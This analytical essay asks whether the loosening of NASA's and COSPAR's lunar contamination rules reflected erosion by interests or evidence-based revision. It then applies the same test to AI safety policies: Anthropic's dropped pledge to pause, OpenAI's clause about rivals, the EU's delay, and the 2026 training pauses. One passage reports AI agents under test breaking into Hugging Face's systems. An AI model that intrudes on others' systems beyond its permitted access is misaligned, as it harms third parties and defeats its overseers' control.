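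## Whether interests or evidence drove the lunar changes

In July 2020 NASA exempted most of the Moon before anyone had finished studying which regions needed protection. In September 2026 it brought back a probability limit for Mars before its outside experts had reported. Both decisions suited an agency in a hurry, which suggests erosion, where a rule gives way to the interests of those it binds. But the lunar rules that emerged in 2021 were fairly close to what the evidence supported, which suggests evidence-based revision. It is easy to fit either explanation to past events, so this section sets out what we would expect to see under each before reviewing the decisions.

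### Two sets of expectations

| | If interests eroded the rule | If new evidence led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change comes when missions are about to make the rule inconvenient | The change follows a discovery |
| Direction | Looser every time | Looser or stricter, depending on the findings |
| Who asks | Operators, and officials responsible for missions | Scientists, including some with no mission at stake |
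| Study and decision | The decision comes first | The study comes first |
| Reversal | The looser rule stays, whatever researchers find later | Regulators tighten the rule again if the findings count against the change |

When a change was made and who asked for it are weak evidence that interests drove it. Agencies with no improper motive also tend to revisit a rule when missions become more frequent, and the people who have to follow a rule are the most likely to notice its faults. Companies' gains from a change are even weaker evidence, since loosening any rule benefits the people it binds. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) quotes the economist Roger Noll, who wrote that every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". It is more useful to examine which way the rules changed, whether the studies came before the decisions,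 and what happened when new findings arrived.

### Six decisions about the Moon

| Decision | Direction | What was known by then |
|---|---|---|
| NASA drops full sterilization, 1963 | Looser | No new finding about the Moon that NASA's own historians mention |
| NASA ends the Apollo quarantine, and COSPAR later removes all requirements | Looser | The samples were dry and sterile |
| COSPAR moves the Moon to Category II, 2008 | Stricter | Indirect signs of polar ice |
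| NASA exempts about 99% of the surface, July 2020 | Looser | Most of the Moon is dry; nothing new to suggest that exhaust stays where it is released |
| COSPAR creates Categories IIa and IIb, June 2021 | Looser than its own old rule, stricter than NASA's directive | A survey, simulations of exhaust, and the National Academies' report on lunar volatiles |
| NASA adopts COSPAR's categories, September 2021 | Stricter than its directive | The same |

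The rules have become both stricter and looser over time, which counts against steady erosion. They were tightened in 2008, four years after President George W. Bush told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. If plans for a crewed landing were enough to weaken contamination rules, a new rule would have been unlikely at that time, and NASA's own advisers would have been even less likely to endorse it. However, the rule required only documents, and the advisers assured NASA that it would not constrain operations. NASA was also not yet buying rides on commercial landers, so the 2008 decision is some evidence of how NASA's ambitions affected the rules, but very little evidence of how companies would affect them.

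**Timing.** Nothing scientists learned in 2019 or early 2020 made contamination of the ice look less likely or less harmful. They had known since Apollo that most of the Moon was dry, and discoveries since 2008 had strengthened the case for protecting the poles. But the number of people about to land had grown. When the National Academies assessed the review board's work in 2020, they heard a "sense of urgency" from scientists, planners of human missions and companies. The reasons they listed included the government's order to return to the Moon in 2024.

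Interests therefore explain why NASA reopened the lunar rules when it did, but that doesn't mean the old rule was right. Hardly anyone landed on the Moon in the decade after 2008, so an overly broad rule could stay in force without burdening anyone much.

The push to relax the lunar rules came mainly from a NASA advisory committee made up largely of companies. Scientists also wanted reform, but their complaints concerned other worlds. Fiona Harrison, who chaired the National Academies' Space Studies Board, said in December 2018 that tight budgets made some of the guidance hard to follow, citing landers on Europa and Mars, SpaceNews reported. Thomas Zurbuchen, NASA's head of science, gave new ideas about life and how to detect it as one reason for revising the rules, according to Space.com's *NASA Advisory Council Recommends Review of Planetary Protection Policies*. Those ideas have little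 relevance to the Moon, where nothing can grow. Most of the people COSPAR's panel surveyed about the Moon in 2020 wanted some kind of safeguard.

According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA to Form Task Force to Review Planetary Protection Guidelines*, NASA had agreed that a task force would propose changes, three committees of the NASA Advisory Council and then the full Council would review them, the National Academies would check them, and COSPAR would seek international agreement. Mike Gold, who chaired the committee behind the idea, said the process "will take, and deserves, time". NASA then announced its lunar directive before COSPAR had considered the change and before the National Academies had studied planetary protection for the Moon. The directive was temporary and left COSPAR's own guidelines unchanged, but this order of events is still what one would expect if the rules were eroding.

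COSPAR's panel studied first and decided afterwards, except on the boundary at 79°S and 86°N, which it took from NASA.

NASA gave up its exemption after less than fifteen months, when COSPAR adopted a stricter rule based partly on evidence that spacecraft exhaust travels away from the landing site. NASA could have kept the exemption if it had been determined to free lunar missions from paperwork, since nobody can force it to follow COSPAR. But this was an easy test of NASA's motives, because the restored duty was only a short report, and no NASA-backed lander had flown under the exemption, so no company had planned a mission around it.

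Companies and agencies most want to land at the poles, so a weaker polar rule would be the clearest sign of erosion. NASA did weaken the rule in July 2020, when it replaced the organic inventory with a list of biological materials. But the change may not have helped the companies, because their engineers already keep lists of plastics and adhesives, and an inventory of microbes, living and dead, could well take more work. The change looks more like a consequence of the review board's purely biological definition of contamination than an attempt to open up the polar ice.

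### What companies and officials asked for

The advisory committee that started the process in November 2018 had representatives of 11 companies and three other members: a space policy scholar, a law professor and a scientist from the Aerospace Corporation. SpacePolicyOnline reported in *New Committee Brings Industry Viewpoint to NAC* that NASA published the members' names only hours before the first meeting, and that there was little debate about the already drafted recommendations. Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and Blue Origin were on the committee and then had employees on the review board.

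The committee wanted NASA to change COSPAR's guidelines and stop using the term "planetary protection". It preferred the treaty's phrase "harmful contamination", which suggests that some contamination is harmless. Gabriel Swiney, a State Department lawyer, told the members that COSPAR's guidelines went further than the treaty, so NASA might not need all its detailed and expensive requirements to comply with international law. Linda Billings, a former consultant to NASA's planetary protection office, called the distinction between the two terms sophistry.

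Gold said that industry basically wanted a seat at the table. It got one, but it didn't get everything it wanted. The Advisory Council reduced the request about the term "planetary protection" to a promise that the task force would look into it, and the review board kept the term. Alan Stern, who chaired the board, said its members felt that people understood the term well enough, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*.

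Jim Bridenstine, NASA's Administrator at the time, needed little persuading. As a congressman he had co-sponsored the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act, which would have barred the government from treating COSPAR's guidelines as U.S. international obligations. The House passed the bill in April 2018, but the Senate had not taken it up by November. He told the committee that people had raised the issue with him long before he joined NASA. This is good evidence that he already had a view when he arrived, though it doesn't show who persuaded him of it.

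The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, the industry's main trade association, supported the same bill. Its president, Eric Stallmer, told a House subcommittee in July 2019 that the federation had "repeatedly endorsed its passage" (*Testimony of Eric Stallmer*, 2019). He valued the bill for its approach to satellite imaging licences and its "minimalist process" for approving new kinds of space activity, but didn't single out the clause on COSPAR. His 13-page testimony, much of it about launch licences and other regulations, never mentioned planetary protection, although the review board was meeting that summer and included someone from the federation. He may have thought the subject was being handled well, or that it mattered less than launch licences.

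The federation became more explicit after the board reported. In *CSF Applauds NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board Report*, it urged NASA to adopt the recommendations early and in full, and Stallmer said that government policy should "encourage and enable" missions to the Moon and Mars. The recommendations it publicly supported included the lunar proposal. But that proposal was for a study of which areas could move to Category I, and the federation did not ask NASA to skip the study.

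Its most detailed requests concerned Mars. In May 2021 it surveyed its members and presented their answers to the National Academies' planetary protection committee (*Presentation to the Committee on Planetary Protection*, 2021). The committee had proposed criteria for places where landers could carry more microbes, such as ground colder than −25°C. One member also wanted to allow some deeper drilling and some melting of the surface. Another welcomed "any steps toward facilitating exploration". A third advised astrobiologists to hurry if their search for life depended on having Mars to themselves, because that was unlikely to last beyond 2050.

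None of these statements includes a request to drop the organic inventory or the exhaust record for the Moon. The 2021 presentation is weak evidence because the meeting was about Mars, but the testimony and the federation's response to the board are somewhat better. Private conversations would leave no public trace, though companies' federal lobbying disclosures might reveal more. Companies also may not have bothered to ask because the lunar requirements were already simple. Joseph Alexander, who chaired the National Academies' 2018 study, told SpacePolicyOnline that the requirements for places such as the Moon and asteroids were "very straightforward and simple", and that only Mars was a concern.

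### A strict test of regulatory capture

People often call it regulatory capture when an industry gets rules it likes. Carpenter and Moss use the term more strictly. For them, capture means that an industry has deliberately and actively steered regulation, "consistently or repeatedly", away from what benefits the public and toward its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

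- define the public interest in a way that critics could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until Congress abolished it, comes closest, but even there they find the industry's role difficult to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but consider false accusations the more common error.

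Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened or left unenforced so that it costs them less. This fits the lunar case better than the classic form of capture that economists used to worry about, in which established firms obtain rules to keep out competitors. Erosion, as defined here, is broader because it doesn't require anyone in industry to have intended or caused the change. NASA could erode a rule for its own convenience without any company asking.

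Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one can infer **the public interest** from the laws Congress has passed. For the Moon, these laws set competing goals. The United States has ratified a treaty that requires it to avoid harmful contamination, but Congress has also told NASA to seek "the fullest commercial use of space", in a provision Stallmer quoted in his testimony. A more practical definition is that lunar rules serve the public when they let future scientists distinguish natural material in the polar ice from what spacecraft brought, at the lowest reasonable cost to missions. Someone who thinks the ice is more valuable as fuel, or that nobody should contaminate it at all, can dispute this definition.

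**A move away from it.** By that standard, NASA's July 2020 directive meets this condition in part, because dropping the exhaust record and the polar organic inventory was a loss, though dropping the list of solid materials for landings far from the poles was not. But one directive that lasted less than fifteen months is hard to describe as consistent or repeated. COSPAR's 2021 policy does better, although it leaves a gap because it does not clearly require a record of the water in a lander's exhaust.

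A chain of events does connect companies to the directive. A committee dominated by companies asked for new rules, and NASA set up a board with four industry members. Their trade association urged NASA to act on the board's report, and the July directives incorporated some of its recommendations, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Gold, who chaired the committee, was a NASA official by the time the agency announced the directive. Without the companies, NASA might well have left the lunar rules unchanged for several more years.

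The evidence that company interests drove the changes is weakest for the most important decisions. The board had proposed a study and expected icy ground near the poles to stay in Category II. NASA decided to act without the study and to replace the polar inventory, and no public statement shows a company asking for either. NASA also had its own reasons, since it wanted to land astronauts near the south pole by 2024 and its Administrator already distrusted COSPAR's influence.

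Bridenstine and his colleagues may have absorbed the industry's outlook. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls this cultural capture. The editors hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture, so shared enthusiasm for commercial spaceflight would count only if companies deliberately encouraged it for their own benefit at the public's expense. They cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the new railroad regulator would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected it. Gold's remarks and Bridenstine's bill have the same limitation as evidence.

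The lunar case therefore fails the strict test. Industry clearly acted, and on one reading it got a looser rule than the public interest required, but nobody has shown that it intended or caused the parts of the change that did harm. The definition also assumes that the regulator is separate from the industry, whereas NASA was writing rules for its own missions. Carpenter and Moss do allow other interests to take the place of industry in their definition. If NASA is the interested party, its intent and action are clear, and the remaining question is whether one short-lived directive is enough to meet the definition.

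### Icy worlds, Mars and the poles

COSPAR loosened its rules for most of the Moon, where companies have many plans. Later, in the 2026 edition of its rules, it tightened those for icy worlds such as Ganymede and Titan, where companies have few. On the face of it, this is what one would expect if strong commercial interests weaken the rules.

The science also predicts this pattern. Some icy worlds may have liquid water under the surface, where an organism from Earth could conceivably multiply, whereas nothing can multiply on the Moon. A panel that ignored commerce would probably still have relaxed the rules for the Moon and tightened those for icy worlds, so we can't tell from the contrast whether interests or evidence drove the changes.

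Places where the science and the commercial interest pull in opposite directions are more informative.

| Place | Interest from companies and crewed programmes | What contamination could spoil | What COSPAR did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the Moon | High | Little locally, though exhaust can reach the poles | Dropped the list of solid materials in 2021 and kept a record of organic engine products |
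| Lunar poles | Very high | The chemical record in the ice | Kept the full organic inventory |
| Mars | High | The search for life | Kept its spore limits after a 2021 proposal to loosen some of them; its panel endorsed an alternative in 2026 |
| Icy worlds | Low | The search for life, and possibly the oceans themselves | Made its stricter categories the default in 2026 |

At the lunar poles and on Mars, interests favoured looser rules while the evidence supported caution. COSPAR kept its inventory requirement for the lunar poles and at first refused to loosen the Martian limits, even though the National Academies had suggested doing so and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation had argued for it. Industry's documented lobbying was heavier over Mars than over the Moon, yet the lunar rules changed first. If lobbying were the main cause, one would expect the Martian rules to have changed first.

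This evidence has limits too. An inventory costs little, so keeping the requirement at the poles took little courage. On Mars, the panel resisted the probabilistic option but accepted it within about five years, as pressure for crewed missions grew.

The decision on icy worlds does provide some evidence about space agencies, because COSPAR's panel recommended the stricter rule even though agencies hold half its ordinary seats and would have to pay for cleaner spacecraft and more elaborate analysis, which costs far more than a list of materials. But the panel also exempted missions already flying or in advanced development, which protected the agencies' current projects. A much better test would be a world where contamination matters little and nobody has commercial plans. If COSPAR relaxed its rules there as readily as it did on the lunar plains, erosion would look much less likely.

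### How confident one can be

Six decisions about one moon are very little evidence, and they aren't independent. COSPAR adopted NASA's boundary in June 2021, and NASA adopted COSPAR's categories that September. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision made before the study is three times as likely under erosion as under revision, and that COSPAR's refusal to exempt most of the Moon is three times as likely under revision. Someone who began with even odds would still have even odds. NASA normally follows COSPAR, so most of the evidence from its return to COSPAR's rules is already counted in COSPAR's refusal. Counting that return as a further factor of three would wrongly make revision look three times as likely as erosion.

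Selection bias is another problem. The lunar rules attract attention because NASA relaxed them just as companies were preparing to land. Rules that survived similar pressure are less likely to become case studies, so the lunar case can't show how often regulators relax rules in these conditions.

Much of the evidence also comes from people involved in the decisions. Elaine Seasly, the NASA official who co-wrote the fullest history of the lunar rules, is a member of COSPAR's panel, as is Silvio Sinibaldi, whose methane simulations bear on whether the relaxation was safe (COSPAR, 2026). Both may be slow to see a self-interested motive in their own institutions.

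Removing biological concerns from the lunar rules was almost certainly sound, whatever anyone's motives. Artemis and the commercial landers very likely determined when the rules changed. COSPAR's 2021 policy looks more like evidence-based revision than erosion, with NASA's boundary as the main exception. NASA's July 2020 exemption looks more like erosion, driven at least as much by the agency's own plans as by companies, but that judgement could easily change. Early drafts of the directive would be the most useful evidence, particularly if they showed who removed the organic inventory and whether anyone at NASA objected.

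## Precautionary AI rules under the same pressures

AI companies and governments have also written rules for harms that nobody had yet observed, and since 2025 they have loosened or postponed several of those rules. The history of the Moon's rules suggests four predictions about how this happens. Legal scholars have compared planetary protection with the regulation of risks on Earth, but no published work appears to compare the Moon's rules with those for AI, so the predictions and any judgment of how well the AI cases fit them are inferences.

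### Four predictions from the lunar record

| Prediction | Basis in the lunar record | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision comes when the regulated activity is imminent | The 2008 rule stood for a decade, until NASA and companies were preparing to land | Revisions that follow new findings, whatever the timetable |
| Disclosure duties outlast binding constraints | Sterilization and quarantine are long gone, and what remains is paperwork | Limits that stay in force, or new ones |
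| The people who loosen a rule present the change as modernization | NASA's Administrator said its rules should keep pace with its "capabilities and plans" | An open admission that the new rule gives something up |
| A body outside the interested parties moderates the result | COSPAR kept an exhaust record for every landing, and NASA then adopted it | A loosening that stands because no outsider could change it |

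The lunar record supports some of these predictions better than others. COSPAR dropped all lunar paperwork in 1983 and brought it back in 2008, so disclosure did not simply outlast the constraints. COSPAR is only partly an outsider, since space agencies hold half the ordinary seats on its panel. Officials describe almost any change as an update, even one that makes a rule stricter, so the prediction about modernization would be hard to disprove.

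### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards each would require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organization GovAI.

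In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards for a model were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

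A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangered the world. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but stronger security against theft by well-resourced attackers is now a recommendation.

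Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. The table compares the two policies for such a model.

| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Put the required safeguards in place or pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
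| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | The same | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| At least one rival has such a model and weak safeguards | The same, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements under the footnote | No promise to delay, but Anthropic must publish its reasons for going ahead |

The last situation will probably be the most common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead will be scarce. One careless rival is enough to rule out the second situation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and promises more only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors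 do the same.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its progress on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover its public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If that argument depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to oversee its mission. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

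**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls the highest security level it defines for model weights "currently not possible".

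The policy relies mainly on a collective action argument. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

None of these reasons is evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic thought in 2023. The change therefore meets half of the definition of erosion, because it loosens a rule without new evidence of lower risk. Whether it meets the other half depends on Anthropic's motives. The collective-action argument may be correct, but a company that only wanted to keep selling its products would also have reason to make it.

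Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without disclosing anything more. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, they write, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

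People on the other side would rather have an honest policy than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they note that the safeguards it had at the time stayed in place. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The owner of the tardigrades on Beresheet similarly kept quiet because he expected a late declaration to cause trouble.

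Anthropic has since strengthened parts of the disclosure system. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In October, it met one of the roadmap's goals nearly three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared the system's results with those of paid outsiders looking for the same weaknesses. This shows that a nonbinding goal can produce work, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it was met.

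### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In its announcement that April, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and attached four conditions. It would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than its rival's.

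Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, in connection with it. The article also covered a separate change that replaced mandatory testing for the risk that models could spread disinformation with voluntary consideration of that risk.

Critics have good reason to distrust the third condition especially. A company that wants to release a product would be judging whether its own release adds much to a danger that others have already created. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old footnote would have encouraged the company to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. If several companies reasoned this way, each could find its own contribution minor while the total risk kept growing. Isaacman's per-mission limit for Mars has the same weakness.

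OpenAI's clause is still more demanding than it first appears. Unlike the lunar exemption of July 2020, it changed no safeguard when it was published, and OpenAI's policy changes after the summer of 2026 made the policy stricter.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit, and on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses and in August 2027 for the products.

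The EU moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

The European Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and neither were some national authorities. It presented the wider package as simplification, while digital-rights groups called it a rollback of protections. The delay does leave people exposed for longer to systems that legislators had already judged risky.

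The Commission's explanation is plausible. Companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist yet, and the EU postponed the duties without repealing them. But the lack of standards is a failure of preparation, and it isn't evidence of whether the systems are safe. The delay also benefits companies that waited more than those that prepared on time. It will look more like an erosion of the rules if the EU postpones the duties again once the standards are available.

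### Laws that became stricter

Over the same period, governments put other AI rules into effect. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate models, fine providers and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU kept these powers on schedule when it postponed the high-risk duties, even though the powers affect some of the richest companies in the world.

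American states have mostly chosen disclosure. Anthropic says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund say California also requires quarterly reports on those risks. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has gone further with an audit law, SB 315. An audit can show whether a company does what it claims in its documents, and nobody systematically checks lunar inventories in this way.

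These laws turned part of a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and companies responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties in California and the EU, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, some of which go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework, which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls weaker than its scaling policy. He also objects that the framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

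Calvin's criticism appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that followed the leak of a draft federal bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways than an existing proposal, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of a model called Mythos. In November he publicly opposed broad federal pre-emption of state laws, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

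The state laws are therefore a counterexample to steady loosening, but a weaker federal law could replace them.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, links the pause to that breach and to OpenAI's finding that a new model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

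On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and asks its teams for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It also monitors all internal model use that involves tools.

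Anthropic's main delay had a different cause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company had raised its standards for training its next generation of models. Anthropic put off the first stage of that training by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

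Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

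*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, is sceptical of the delay. Only Anthropic can confirm it, because nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its October stock-market prospectus, then presented it as leadership on safety eleven days after its shares began trading. It also released new versions of two models in November. The post concedes that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

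Even on the sceptical reading, the delay is relevant to the argument for version 3.0. Anthropic had dropped its pledge partly because pausing alone could leave it behind. Later the same year it delayed alone, and it had earlier held Mythos back from February to June, losing much of its lead by Amodei's account. A company can evidently wait for some weeks or months even if its rivals don't. This doesn't show that it could sustain an indefinite pause, which the old policy might have required, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

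He presents the delay as voluntary. Anthropic chose the standard, the date and the test for resuming, and it can choose differently next time. OpenAI has similar freedom, although its board's safety committee oversees some of its decisions. The pauses show that competition does not always prevent caution, but customers and governments cannot rely on them as they could on an enforceable rule.

### How AI differs from the Moon

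Planetary protection rules for the Moon mainly protect knowledge. COSPAR still introduces its policy by citing the need to protect scientific investigation. A bad lunar rule could leave a chemist in the 2040s unable to tell ancient water from spacecraft exhaust. AI failures, however, can injure people who are alive now, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon that a model helped someone make.

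On the Moon, disclosure can partly remedy contamination, because a chemist can use a good exhaust record to subtract the contamination from her measurements. A Risk Report can't undo an attack on a hospital, and it helps only if a government, a customer or the company's own board reads it in time and acts on it. Replacing a limit with a report therefore gives up much more protection in AI than on most of the Moon, where the organisms the limit was meant to control couldn't grow.

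The evidence of harm also differs. AI developers have no finding comparable to the one that microbes pose almost no risk on the lunar surface. Their systems have broken into other organizations' computers, and OpenAI concluded that a sealed test environment is not enough to contain a highly capable model. AI rules on cybersecurity are therefore no longer based only on predicted harm. Rules on the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, still are, and an intrusion into one company's servers is weak evidence of how likely those cases are.

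AI companies also write many of their own rules. NASA did the same in July 2020, when it wrote an exemption that covered its own missions, but it had an established international standard to return to. Anthropic's board approves changes to its scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic is not expected to follow a version maintained by a scientific body, because none exists.

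Competition also matters more in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to careless rivals in their policies, whereas NASA did not defend its lunar directive by arguing that another agency would contaminate the ice anyway. A lunar team could meet its duties with a few documents, but AI safeguards can take a fifth more computing or erase several months of a commercial lead. The temptation to loosen the rules is therefore greater in AI, which makes the stricter steps of 2026 more impressive than COSPAR's decision to keep an inventory at the poles.

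### Which predictions survive

**Revision when the activity is imminent.** This prediction holds if "imminent" refers to the burden of complying with the rule. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, such systems were already in use, but the deadline for compliance was approaching. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and others did not, had not yet arisen. It had made a smaller change of the same kind in May 2025, when it narrowed its next security standard to exclude more kinds of attack by insiders in the same month that it put the standard into force. Anthropic argued that insiders had little effect on the threats the standard addressed, which may be true, but the timing fits the pattern in the lunar record.

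The stricter changes mostly had other triggers. OpenAI tightened its controls after a breach, much as COSPAR restored the paperwork for lunar missions after signs of ice. The Commission's new powers took effect on a date that legislators had set two years earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is weaker evidence about timing than the EU's deadline, because it went from version 1.0 to version 3.4 in less than three years, so almost any change would fall close to some new capability.

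Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy closely fits the prediction that disclosure outlasts constraints, because it dropped a pledge to stop and added two kinds of public report. California and New York also chose disclosure as the main duty. But Anthropic gave up a constraint on future models and kept the protections it already operated. Safeguards already in daily use seem harder to abandon than promises about ones that don't exist yet. The EU is a partial exception to the prediction, because it postponed record-keeping for high-risk systems along with the other duties. Its power to restrict general-purpose models, which is a binding constraint, took effect on time, though its value depends on whether the Commission is willing to use it.

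The prediction is best supported for voluntary rules, and it should worry people more for AI than it did for the Moon. Lunar reports have blank fields, and NASA officials have questioned their value. If AI reporting declined in a similar way, outsiders would have little to judge by, because the limits would already be gone.

**Presentation as modernization** is not a useful test, because the wording reveals very little about whether a change loosens or tightens the rules. The EU spoke of simplification and OpenAI of a changing landscape, which is close to what NASA said in 2020, but OpenAI also presented its stricter November rules as progress. Anthropic called its policy a "living document", but it also admitted that parts of its original plan had failed and explained that it could not keep some commitments on its own. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on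 version 3.0, called the move away from implied promises to pause that version's biggest change. That is more candid than anything NASA published about its polar inventory.

The prediction that an outside body would moderate the result has mostly failed so far for the companies' own policies. COSPAR's decision led NASA to restore the exhaust record, but no outsider has made Anthropic restore any part of its pledge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained some power over reviews, but Anthropic created the trust. Anthropic wrote in February that no well-established organizations existed for reviewing Risk Reports. Some review has begun. According to Mowshowitz's October post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR can publish its doubts but cannot require a different decision.

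Governments come closer to COSPAR's role, and unlike COSPAR, they can make a standard binding. According to Mathur, Amodei now proposes mandatory testing by agencies or licensed organizations, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and regulators who can block the training or release of a model. Such a regulator would be more independent of the companies than COSPAR is of the space agencies.

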